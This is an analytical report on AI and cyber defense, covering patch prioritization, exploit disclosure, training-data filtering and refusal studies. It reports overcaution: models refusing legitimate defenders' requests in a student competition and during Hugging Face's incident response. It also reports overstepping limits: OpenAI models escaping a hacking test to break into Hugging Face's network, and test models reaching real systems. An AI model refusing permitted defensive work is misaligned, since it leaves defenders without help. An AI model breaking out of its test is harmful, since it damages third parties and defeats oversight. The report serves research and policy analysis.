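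But specialists had spent five months on this network, with help from the country's cyber security agency, and still left the router misconfigured. Few companies take that much care. The mistake is therefore at least as strong evidence that complete hygiene is unattainable as it is that hygiene would have kept the models out.

A more serious limitation is that no person or AI system was monitoring Zero Energy or responding to alarms. Fifteen hours might be long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder and disconnect some machines, but many teams are slower. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. OpenAI's models also ran with their safeguards disabled, so an ordinary customer could not simply have asked for the same attack.

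### What attackers have done with AI so far

Real attackers using AI have mostly exploited weaknesses that basic hygiene is supposed to remove. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using programs written for red teams that automate parts of an intrusion with AI, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

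During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Like Joyce's hackers, they seem to have had little need for more advanced techniques.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described the danger in the same terms earlier in November, when he said that the risk comes from vulnerabilities that organizations have "tolerated for far too long" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). For years a company could leave an obscure machine unpatched and probably get away with it, because finding the machine and working out how to exploit it would have taken someone days of skilled labor.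 That was never good hygiene, but it was often a reasonable gamble, and it is a much worse one now that a night's work costs $168.

So NCC Group's description of how attackers get in still fits most of what the NCSC has seen. It is less certain that ordinary upkeep will be enough from now on, because models are also getting better at finding flaws that nobody has patched. The testing company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find zero-days in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63 percent of the challenges rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Even an administrator who installs every patch on the day it comes out must rely on the rest of the network's design for any protection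 from a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

Defenders can use the same ability. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Each fix removes a flaw that an attacker might have found, but it also gives administrators, who were already behind, more patching to do.

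The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by recommending more basic hygiene. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns all organizations, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. To patch in hours rather than six weeks, an administrator needs automatic updates, a way to undo the ones that break something, and permission to interrupt people's work, but no more attack knowledge.

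### Why hygiene stays incomplete

Critics of the hygiene claim reply that nobody does all of it, and that a determined attacker needs only the gaps that remain. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a company has 500 machines, and each independently has a 99.5 percent chance of being fully patched on a given day, every machine will be patched on only about 8 percent of days. On the other days, an attacker who checks all 500 will find at least one with a known flaw.

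Such and colleagues found that some security gaps result from the service a firm sells. The web developer they studied had to keep many old browsers to test customers' sites, so its systems had the flaws of every version. The hotel business let guests connect any device they brought. Neither firm could have stopped without giving up part of what it sold, though an inspector could call both practices bad hygiene.

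*Mind the security gap* notes that attackers have compromised prominent British organizations that held a Cyber Essentials certificate at the time. It asks whether the fault lay in the controls, the scheme's requirements or the certificate's scope, meaning which of an organization's systems it covers. A firm can pass an inspection that covers only its main office and still have a forgotten server somewhere else.

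Partial hygiene still helps. Patching 490 of 500 machines leaves an intruder far fewer places to start, and if ordinary accounts have few privileges, breaking into one of the other ten may not give access to anything important. Opportunistic attackers may never find those ten. But hygiene mainly delays an attacker who will check every machine, and the delay helps little unless somebody notices the attacker in time.

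## Which defensive tasks need details of attacks?

Noticing an intruder takes more knowledge of attacks than installing a patch does. The table sorts ten common defensive tasks by how much attack knowledge the person doing them needs, assuming that person can follow published advice such as CIS's guides to secure settings.

| Task | Level needed | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Installing patches | Almost none | That a patch is available |
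| Scanning machines for known flaws | Almost none | How to read the scanner's report |
| Keeping backups | Attack statistics | That ransomware is common and intruders delete any backups they can reach |
| Choosing which patches to install first | Attack statistics | Which flaws attackers are exploiting |
| Applying secure settings | Attack statistics | Which settings matter most, and which guide fits the system |
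| Reading logs and alerts | Technique description | What traces an attack leaves, such as one failed login on each of a thousand accounts |
| Writing detection rules | Technique description, sometimes exploit detail | Which of those traces rarely occur in normal work |
| Investigating a break-in | Technique description, plus the exploit detail the intruder left behind | How the steps of an attack fit together |
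| Analyzing malware | Exploit detail | How to read hostile code |
| Penetration testing | Exploit detail | How to make an exploit work on the client's system |

Ranum argued in his 2000 column that testers can almost always look for a flaw without exploiting it. A scanner can check which version of Sendmail a mail server runs, for example, and recommend an upgrade. This sometimes gives the wrong answer, because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number. Some people would put scanning much lower in the table, because running an exploit is the surest way to find out whether it works on a machine. That would settle the cases where the version number is unreliable, but the owner could also check with the supplier.

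Applying secure settings takes little attack knowledge as long as nothing goes wrong. An administrator can switch off an outdated protocol because a guide recommends it. If the payroll program then stops working, whoever decides whether to make an exception needs a description of the attack techniques that the setting prevents.

Some detection rules describe behavior, such as a word processor launching a command-line tool. A rule for that behavior will catch many different malicious attachments, and its author needs only a description of the technique. Other rules, called signatures, match one exploit, perhaps by a sequence of characters that it always sends. To write a signature, an analyst needs the exploit itself or a recording of someone using it. Companies that sell antivirus programs and network sensors can write signatures for all their customers.

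Malware analysts and people who investigate break-ins work with exploit details every day, but the attacker has already supplied them. An analyst might read the script from a phishing attachment to learn which server it contacts, so the company can block it. The analyst has to understand the script but doesn't need to know how to write one. Penetration testers need more skill, because they must write exploits or adapt other people's until they work.

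The top five tasks are all routine maintenance, which fits the critics' view that most defenders need to know little about attacks. But a little knowledge of attacks makes a large difference in choosing patches, and several researchers have measured that difference.

### Which patches to install first

Many organizations rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects factors such as whether a stranger can exploit the flaw over the internet and how much damage that would do. It doesn't measure whether attackers actually exploit the flaw. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attacks have been observed on only about 6 percent of published flaws.

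Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, checked how well a flaw's severity score predicts whether attackers will exploit it. They compared 49,599 flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database with records from the antivirus company Symantec, which listed 1,277 flaws that attackers had exploited. By their counts, an organization that fixed every flaw scoring 6 or higher would have fixed 27,884 flaws, or 56 percent of the total, and 79 percent of the exploited ones. A random selection of the same size would have included about 56 percent of the exploited ones.

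That comparison could mislead, because a flaw in a rare program might never appear in Symantec's records, whatever its score. Allodi and Massacci therefore borrowed the case-control method from medicine. Researchers had used it to link smoking with lung cancer by comparing how many cancer patients smoked with how many healthy people of similar age and other characteristics did. Allodi and Massacci drew random samples of flaws that resembled the exploited ones in their technical features, then tested how well the score predicted exploitation. They concluded that patching by severity alone reduces risk by about 3 percent, and that adding evidence that an exploit exists could raise the reduction to as much as 60 percent. They published a fuller version in a journal in 2014.

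Most of that gain came from the black market. Criminals were selling more than 90 exploit kits, packages that attack the computers of people who visit a website, and these contained exploits for 114 flaws. Symantec had recorded attacks on about three-quarters of those flaws, compared with 4 percent of flaws whose exploits appeared in a public database but not in the kits, and 2 percent of the rest. So a published exploit was a much weaker sign of real attacks than an exploit sold in a kit. But an organization that patched only the 114 flaws in the kits would have missed more than 90 percent of the exploited ones.

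The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) combines many such signals. Every day it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published flaw within the next 30 days. In March 2025, *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which develops the system, compared it with the rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or higher for severity. The severity rule would have meant fixing 50.7 percent of about 239,000 flaws, including 74.6 percent of those that attackers exploited over the next month. With EPSS, fixing 6 percent of the flaws would have caught about as many of the exploited ones. The result for severity is close to what Allodi and Massacci found twelve years earlier.

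Empirical Security has an interest in the outcome, and its test was fairly easy because attackers keep exploiting old flaws. According to the Cyentia Institute, 38 percent of exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. A system with data showing that attackers have exploited a flaw every month for years can safely predict that they will do so again next month.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, set a harder test by using only new flaws. They looked at each flaw 30 days after publication and left out any that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already put on its list of exploited flaws. They then assumed a security team had time to examine only 5 percent of the rest, and counted how many of the team's choices CISA added to its list over the next 180 days. The table lists their results after those of Empirical Security.

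| Flaws considered | Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws with a severity score, March 2025 | Severity of 7 or higher | About 121,000 (50.7%) | 74.6% |
| The same flaws | Highest EPSS | About 14,000 (6%) | About the same |
| 38,368 published from March to December 2025 | Highest severity | 1,919 | 5 of 40 |
| The same flaws | Highest EPSS | 1,919 | 16 of 40 |
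| 15,141 published from January to March 2026 | Highest severity | 758 | 4 of 11 |
| The same flaws | Highest EPSS | 758 | 3 of 11 |

For the 2025 flaws, choosing at random would have caught about 2 of the 40. Severity scores caught 5 and EPSS caught 16, so both methods helped. One weakness of severity scores is that many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored 9.8, and the selection had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the ones published earliest. The luckiest possible choice would have raised the total for severity from 5 to 9, still well below the 16 for EPSS.

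Severity did slightly better than EPSS in early 2026, but a different way of breaking ties could have put its count anywhere from 1 to 5, and eleven flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later added to its list were in neither selection. The list is also incomplete, because attackers can exploit a flaw without CISA learning of it.

Another option is to patch whatever is on CISA's list. Of the flaws published between March and December 2025, 92 were on it within 30 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo left these out of their test and counted only the 40 that were added later. An organization that ignored both scoring systems and patched those 92 would have covered 70 percent of the flaws that reached the list in about seven months, with far less work than examining 1,919. But CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have exploited it, so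 this rule does not protect the earliest victims.

Some of the evidence behind these lists and scores is exploit code, which somebody has to collect. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced that version 5 would replace version 4 on June 15, 2026. On the company's own measure of accuracy, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfection scores 1, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Part of the work on version 5 went into a program that finds and classifies published exploit code. People who publish exploits therefore help administrators who will never read one, although they may help attackers more.

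### Does publishing exploits help defenders?

Full disclosure means announcing a flaw publicly, with enough detail to exploit it and sometimes with a working tool. In his 2000 column, Ranum listed five arguments for it and rejected all of them.

Supporters said published details teach programmers to avoid similar mistakes. Ranum answered that programmers already knew about the common mistakes. The Morris worm, a program that spread itself across the internet, had exploited one of them, buffer overflows, in 1988.

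Supporters also said that publication forces suppliers to write patches and forces users to install them. Ranum thought that suppliers who cared about security would act anyway and that the others mostly wouldn't. As for users, he cited a survey in which Dan Farmer found that well over half of the sites he examined ran web servers with documented flaws. Even a diligent administrator couldn't watch for announcements all day, and attackers began using a new tool within hours.

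Ranum disputed the argument that criminals already know about the flaws. He said that usually only a few do until someone publishes them. After that, "script kiddies", his term for people who can run attack tools but couldn't write them, know too. He also rejected the last argument, that defenders need exploits to test their own systems, for the reason given earlier.

He conceded that some suppliers probably act only under pressure, but he wanted that pressure to come from legal liability. He also thought anyone determined to publish an exploit should warn users two or three weeks ahead, so they could turn off the affected program.

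Ranum was arguing mostly from experience. Twenty years later, the Cyentia Institute, a data-analysis firm, tested some of these claims with records from Kenna Security, a company that helps organizations decide what to patch. Its *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited, and found that attacks were spreading faster than organizations were fixing the flaws for about 9 of the 15 months studied. When someone released exploit code before the patch was available, that period was 12 months.

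The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* extended the analysis to nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 through 2020 and used patching records from almost 500 organizations. When exploit code came before the patch, exploitation happened 98 days earlier on average. The analysts then considered whether publishing exploit code early might help defenders enough to make up for this.

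Organizations took 63 days on average to fix flaws when the exploit came first, compared with 53 days when the patch came first, which counts against the idea that early exploits pushed people to patch. Signatures also tended to come out later when the exploit came first. This counts against the possibility that attacks only seemed to start earlier because the published code let security companies write signatures sooner, and so detect attacks that sensors would otherwise have missed. The analysts suspected that a surprise release disrupts the usual cooperation, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and everyone prepares before the announcement.

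They also compared exploited flaws with and without published exploit code. Those with code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organizations. An earlier report in the series, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*, found that detections of exploitation rise fivefold once exploit code is published.

These figures favor Ranum, but they probably overstate his case. A flaw that is easy to exploit will attract both researchers who publish code and criminals who would have attacked it anyway. The analysts partly dealt with this by looking only at flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely, where the gap grew to nearly 30-fold, but such flaws still vary in difficulty. Sensors may also detect an attack more easily when it uses published code. And exploit code sometimes appears before a patch because criminals were already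 using the flaw and somebody published what they had found, in which case the attacks led to the publication.

The size of the effect is also unsettled. Volume 6 put the shift at 47 days, and the analysts warned against relying on either number because the gap grows the longer they follow each flaw. Withholding code also doesn't stop all attacks, since about two-thirds of the exploited flaws in Volume 7 had no published exploit code.

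Much of the evidence is about timing, and it supports withholding an exploit until the patch is out more strongly than it supports never releasing it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, allows an extra 30 days for patching before it publishes full details, a compromise that the Cyentia Institute praised. Programmers and researchers can still learn from the flaw, while most attackers have to wait. But a typical organization now takes about six weeks to patch even the flaws on CISA's list, so many would still be exposed when the details came out.

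AI models have made such delays less useful, because some can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. ExploitGym, a test published in May 2026, measures this ability on 898 real flaws. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them and GPT-5.5 on 120, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). At those rates, withholding the code would still have kept most attackers from exploiting most of the flaws, but later models are better at this kind of work.

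The people who need exploit details for defense, such as those who write detection signatures and the software vendor's programmers, could get them privately, and many already do. But private sharing works only if someone can tell defenders from attackers. AI companies have the same difficulty telling them apart when a customer asks a model for help with attack code.

### The Hugging Face incident

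Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* of July 16, 2026 reported that an AI agent, a system that carries out long series of actions on its own, had broken into part of the company's network.

The intruding agent got in with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face's computers process the datasets on its site. One flaw involved the program that loads a dataset, and the other involved a template in the dataset's configuration. These flaws let the agent run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then gained deeper control of that machine, collected passwords and keys for other systems, and spread into several internal groups of computers over a weekend. It worked from many temporary computing environments and kept moving its control channel from one public service to another.

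Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and these models helped the company spot the intrusion. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had altered any public models or datasets, but was still checking whether it had reached customers' data. Staff closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

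Hugging Face also had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. It used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from distraction. This took hours, while such work usually takes days.

The responders first tried leading commercial models, which run on the provider's computers. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The company ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside its network.

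The responders already had the intruder's commands and were asking what those commands had done, not how to break into anything. A safeguard that scans for attack material will find more of it in a request like this than in a beginner's request for help with an attack.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access, which places fewer restrictions on verified defenders. Hugging Face followed up with a longer report. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", which suggests they did some of it. It counted about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed.

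People soon used the episode to argue against safeguards. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Sacks thought that restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform only made the United States less competitive. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that won't refuse to examine hostile code. He had a commercial reason to say this, because his business depends on open models, but he had also just been through such an attack. Willison, an independent programmer and blogger, thought the restrictions might be making people less safe.

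The company was more careful in its own disclosure. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaints on to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

That caution seems right. The safeguards obstructed a legitimate investigation, but Hugging Face didn't say how much time it lost, and it still finished within hours. A small firm without suitable hardware or AI specialists might have been unable to finish. But one investigation can't show how many attacks the same safeguards prevent. The intruder is also a poor example of what criminals can do with commercial models, because OpenAI had relaxed the restrictions on its models for the test.

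### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It covers 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working systems from professional attackers. Every request came from someone with permission to defend the system, but the models still refused 12.2 percent of them, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6 percent.

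Requests that contained security-sensitive words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two sets as equivalent in meaning, but students wrote the requests for whatever problem they had at the time, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the words.

The listed words can't explain most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2 percent implies that only about 5 percent of requests contained them, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were answers to requests with none of these words. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals by computer. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, predictions based on sensitive words and statements of permission together scored 0.572, while predictions based on a numerical summary of each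 request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to attack requests, and vocabulary was only part of that resemblance.

The models' refusal rates bear little relation to how much attack knowledge each task requires. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening, 34.3 percent about malware analysis, 22.7 percent about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9 percent about responding to incidents and none about analyzing logs. Hardening is a hygiene task that mostly means applying secure settings, and an administrator can do much of it knowing only attack statistics. Reading logs for signs of an intruder takes more knowledge of attacks.

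A student who wants to stop intruders from opening a remote shell needs advice about settings, but has to mention the remote shell to ask for it. "Shell" is also the ordinary word for the command line on a Linux computer, which administrators use all day. Anyone who tries to separate attack from defense by looking for suspicious language will therefore also flag a lot of text about routine security practices.

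The models refused more often when students said the work was authorized. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the competition or said the student was on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of requests that didn't. When a request contained both such a statement and a sensitive word, the refusal rate was 50 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat these claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too. A typed claim is poor evidence of permission, so the refusals weren't entirely unreasonable, but the models had no better way to check.

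All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse different things. Refusals were still a problem in July 2026, when Hugging Face encountered them. Willison found that Claude Fable 5 refused even to proofread his article about the incident and passed his request to a less capable model.

In both the competition and the Hugging Face case, the problem was refusal rather than missing knowledge. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission from requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, so in some cases the model could already do the work it had refused. Rewording would not have helped a model that had never learned what the commands in the log did.

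## What happens when an AI model gets less attack training?

A developer who wants a model to be less useful to attackers can change what it learns instead of making it refuse more requests. The developer can filter attack text out of the pretraining data or leave out cyber task training. In cyber task training, a model repeatedly tries to find a flaw or break into a practice system, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. In the Sendmail case, a filtered model would never have read about the malicious email, while a model without task training might have read every account of it but would never have practiced writing such an email.

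Researchers have studied filtering mostly on biology and medicine. The main evidence about task training comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models. Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, and its maker can't recall the copies they have downloaded, so the researchers wanted the model to lack this knowledge in the first place.

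Their filter starts with a word list. They used a language model to pick out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky topics, then searched all the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, stayed in without further checks, which kept the amount of computation low.

The rest can go to a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labeled examples. This step is useful because a harmless document, such as a newspaper report on a hospital outbreak, might contain several of the listed words but no instructions for making a weapon. The classifier estimates the probability that a document contains the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes the document if the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones.

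For the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues used only the word list and dropped every document it flagged, 8.42 percent of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared this strict rule with the two-stage filter. The word list flagged 9.36 percent of documents in that phase, and the classifier cleared almost half of them. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training did.

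O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the model still trained on plenty of harmless biology. Ordinary web pages would have left less science in the training data.

### What the filtered models lacked

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, when random guessing should score 25, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model judged each answer without seeing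 the others.

In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored much lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than a model treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how an already trained model processes chosen topics. The filtered models showed no overall loss in subjects outside biology.

Filtering did best when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, which anyone who has downloaded a model can attempt by training it further on the missing material. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after pretraining could. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the extra training used Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, so it had probably hidden the knowledge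 without removing it.

An attack of this size took 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could continue for longer. They think the harder part would be collecting good text to train on, since WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their documents and questions. Collecting it would be much easier in computer security, where anyone can download the MITRE catalogue and thousands of published exploits for free.

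The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone gave it to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

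A filtered model with a search engine may therefore be able to look up much of what it never learned, which would help defenders as well as attackers. But the abstracts contained the answers, whereas a log of an intruder's commands, like the one at Hugging Face, doesn't include explanations of them. To interpret the log, a filtered model would also have needed a manual, and somebody would have had to know which one to fetch.

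O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to overcome than missing ones. This added little protection, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Removing words instead of documents

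A filter that judges whole documents must keep or discard each one whole. Suppose an incident report has three pages of advice on backups and one line of exploit code. Keeping the report lets the model learn the exploit, but dropping it loses the advice. Models can learn even from small fragments. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, and it picked up basic French from the little that some of them quoted.

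In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

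For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged biology ability less than filtering documents did. Rathi and Radford measured the medical loss by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing power the token-filtered model had used, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and their answers to patients' questions were about ten times less likely to be correct.

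The effect of both methods grew with model size. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to filter a commercial model, although 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards.

Token filtering could in principle remove the exploit from a security incident report and leave the advice, but it would need a classifier that can tell which lines are dangerous. That may be harder than spotting medical words, because attackers and administrators type many of the same commands.

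### Why Anthropic decided against filtering for weapons

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has explained on X why the company considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons but decided it wasn't the right fit. He granted that the idea is attractive because, if a model knows nothing about a dangerous subject, its developer needn't worry about people stealing it or tricking it into ignoring its rules.

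However, when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the models' abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic preferred to screen conversations with separate classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a new way to evade them.

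This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two probably measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues quizzed fairly weak models on facts. Wei was concerned with whether much stronger models could help someone make a weapon, and a strong model may work out a missing fact from related ones it learned. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering worked better on larger models counts against this explanation, although even their largest model was far smaller than a commercial one. Wei gave no figures and didn't describe the filters, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disappointing result came from the method and how much from how Anthropic applied it.

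O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. Attack knowledge seems to be partly of each kind. The exact message that exploited Sendmail is a precise fact that appeared in few places. But understanding how a buffer overflow takes over a program draws on knowledge of how programs use memory. A model can learn that from ordinary programming manuals and millions of harmless programs, and filtering it out would make the model a bad programmer.

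Wei conceded that filtering might be worthwhile for other threats, particularly in areas with few legitimate uses. Computer security fits that exception poorly, because network defenders read much of the same material as attackers.

### The nearest thing to a test on security text

A few searches of the research literature turned up no experiment that trained otherwise identical models with and without attack text and then compared their skill at attack and defense. The closest one found was in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), who trained 800-million-parameter models on general text and up to four special subjects, including cybersecurity. One model was trained only on the general text, and each of the others was also trained on one special subject.

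The researchers then measured how well each model predicted text in the subjects left out of its training data. The score is the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to predict the text equally well, so a filtered model that predicts security papers only as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through its training scores 0.5. Filtering barely affected prediction of general text, where the average score was 0.99. In another series of models, with up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the missing subjects widened with model size.

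The experiment provides only limited evidence about attack knowledge. Roland and colleagues removed academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, which cover defense as well as attack. Those papers made up only 0.25% of the training text, and the general web pages presumably still included some about security. The researchers also averaged their main results over several subjects. Most importantly, they measured how well models predict text, which is a different skill from attacking or defending computers.

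They did find a practical problem that would affect any filter. In one experiment, they labeled only half the training data by subject and treated the rest as harmless. The filtered model still scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, so it had learned most of that material from the text that remained. Their own method did better, scoring 0.60. It puts what the model learns about each special subject into a separate small module that the developer can later switch off.

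*RedSage* (2026), which presents a model specialized in security, describes a classifier that the developers used to find security text in a large collection of web pages. They wanted to keep this text, but the same classifier could be used to filter it out. On test data, it found 90.2 percent of the security documents, and 93.8 percent of the documents it picked out were about security. Used as a filter, it would leave roughly a tenth of the security text in the training data. Separating descriptions of attacks from advice on stopping them is surely harder than separating security text from everything else, which is all this classifier had to do.

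### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Filtering might also affect how well a model refuses. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model needs to know dangerous material to tell it apart from related harmless material. They put a marker before dangerous sentences in the training text, then trained the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Customers never get the marker, so the model should refuse their dangerous questions.

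Lee and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training on a model with 14 billion parameters. The ordinary version refused 97 of 166 questions about virology, a subject close to the dangerous one but with many innocent uses. The version that had also learned the dangerous answers refused 33. They also varied how many of those answers were correct. Across 24 runs, models that had learned more of the dangerous material tended to refuse more selectively, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would be perfect).

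Rathi and Radford seem to have found the reverse. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Both results could be right. A model may not need to know much medicine to recognize a medical question and refuse it. It probably needs to know more to refuse one medical question and answer another that closely resembles it.

Security needs the finer kind of judgment. In the student competition, models refused requests about hardening, a routine protective task, most often. If Lee and colleagues are right, a model that knew less about attacks would wrongly refuse more such requests.

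Lee and colleagues also tried their method on security, where it balanced safety and usefulness better than refusal training or attempts to erase knowledge from finished models. They didn't compare it with filtering, so the result doesn't show that marking works better than filtering. Their method also assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. The model still contains the dangerous answers, and anyone with a copy could put the marker back to get them.

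### Leaving out the practice

Anthropic has tried to limit cyber ability through training choices as well as safeguards. It tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber ability "differentially", meaning more than the model's other abilities. It did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on security tasks. Opus 5's pretraining data still included public web pages, which contain plenty of writing about attacks, so the model is a test of removing practice on security tasks, not of removing text about attacks.

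Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with the more powerful Mythos 5, and switched off the safeguards that would have blocked the work. The tests cover different parts of an attack:

- In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets a widely used open-source program and a way to feed data into it, but no hints. It must find a flaw and then turn it into an exploit. The lowest passing grade is for making the program crash through a memory error, and the highest is for taking control of what it does next.
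- In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser. It must use one of them to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere.
- ExploitBench supplies 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, together with the patch for each. The model must write the exploit.
- CyScenarioBench sets attacks with many stages, in which the model has to choose its route and recover from mistakes.

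| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
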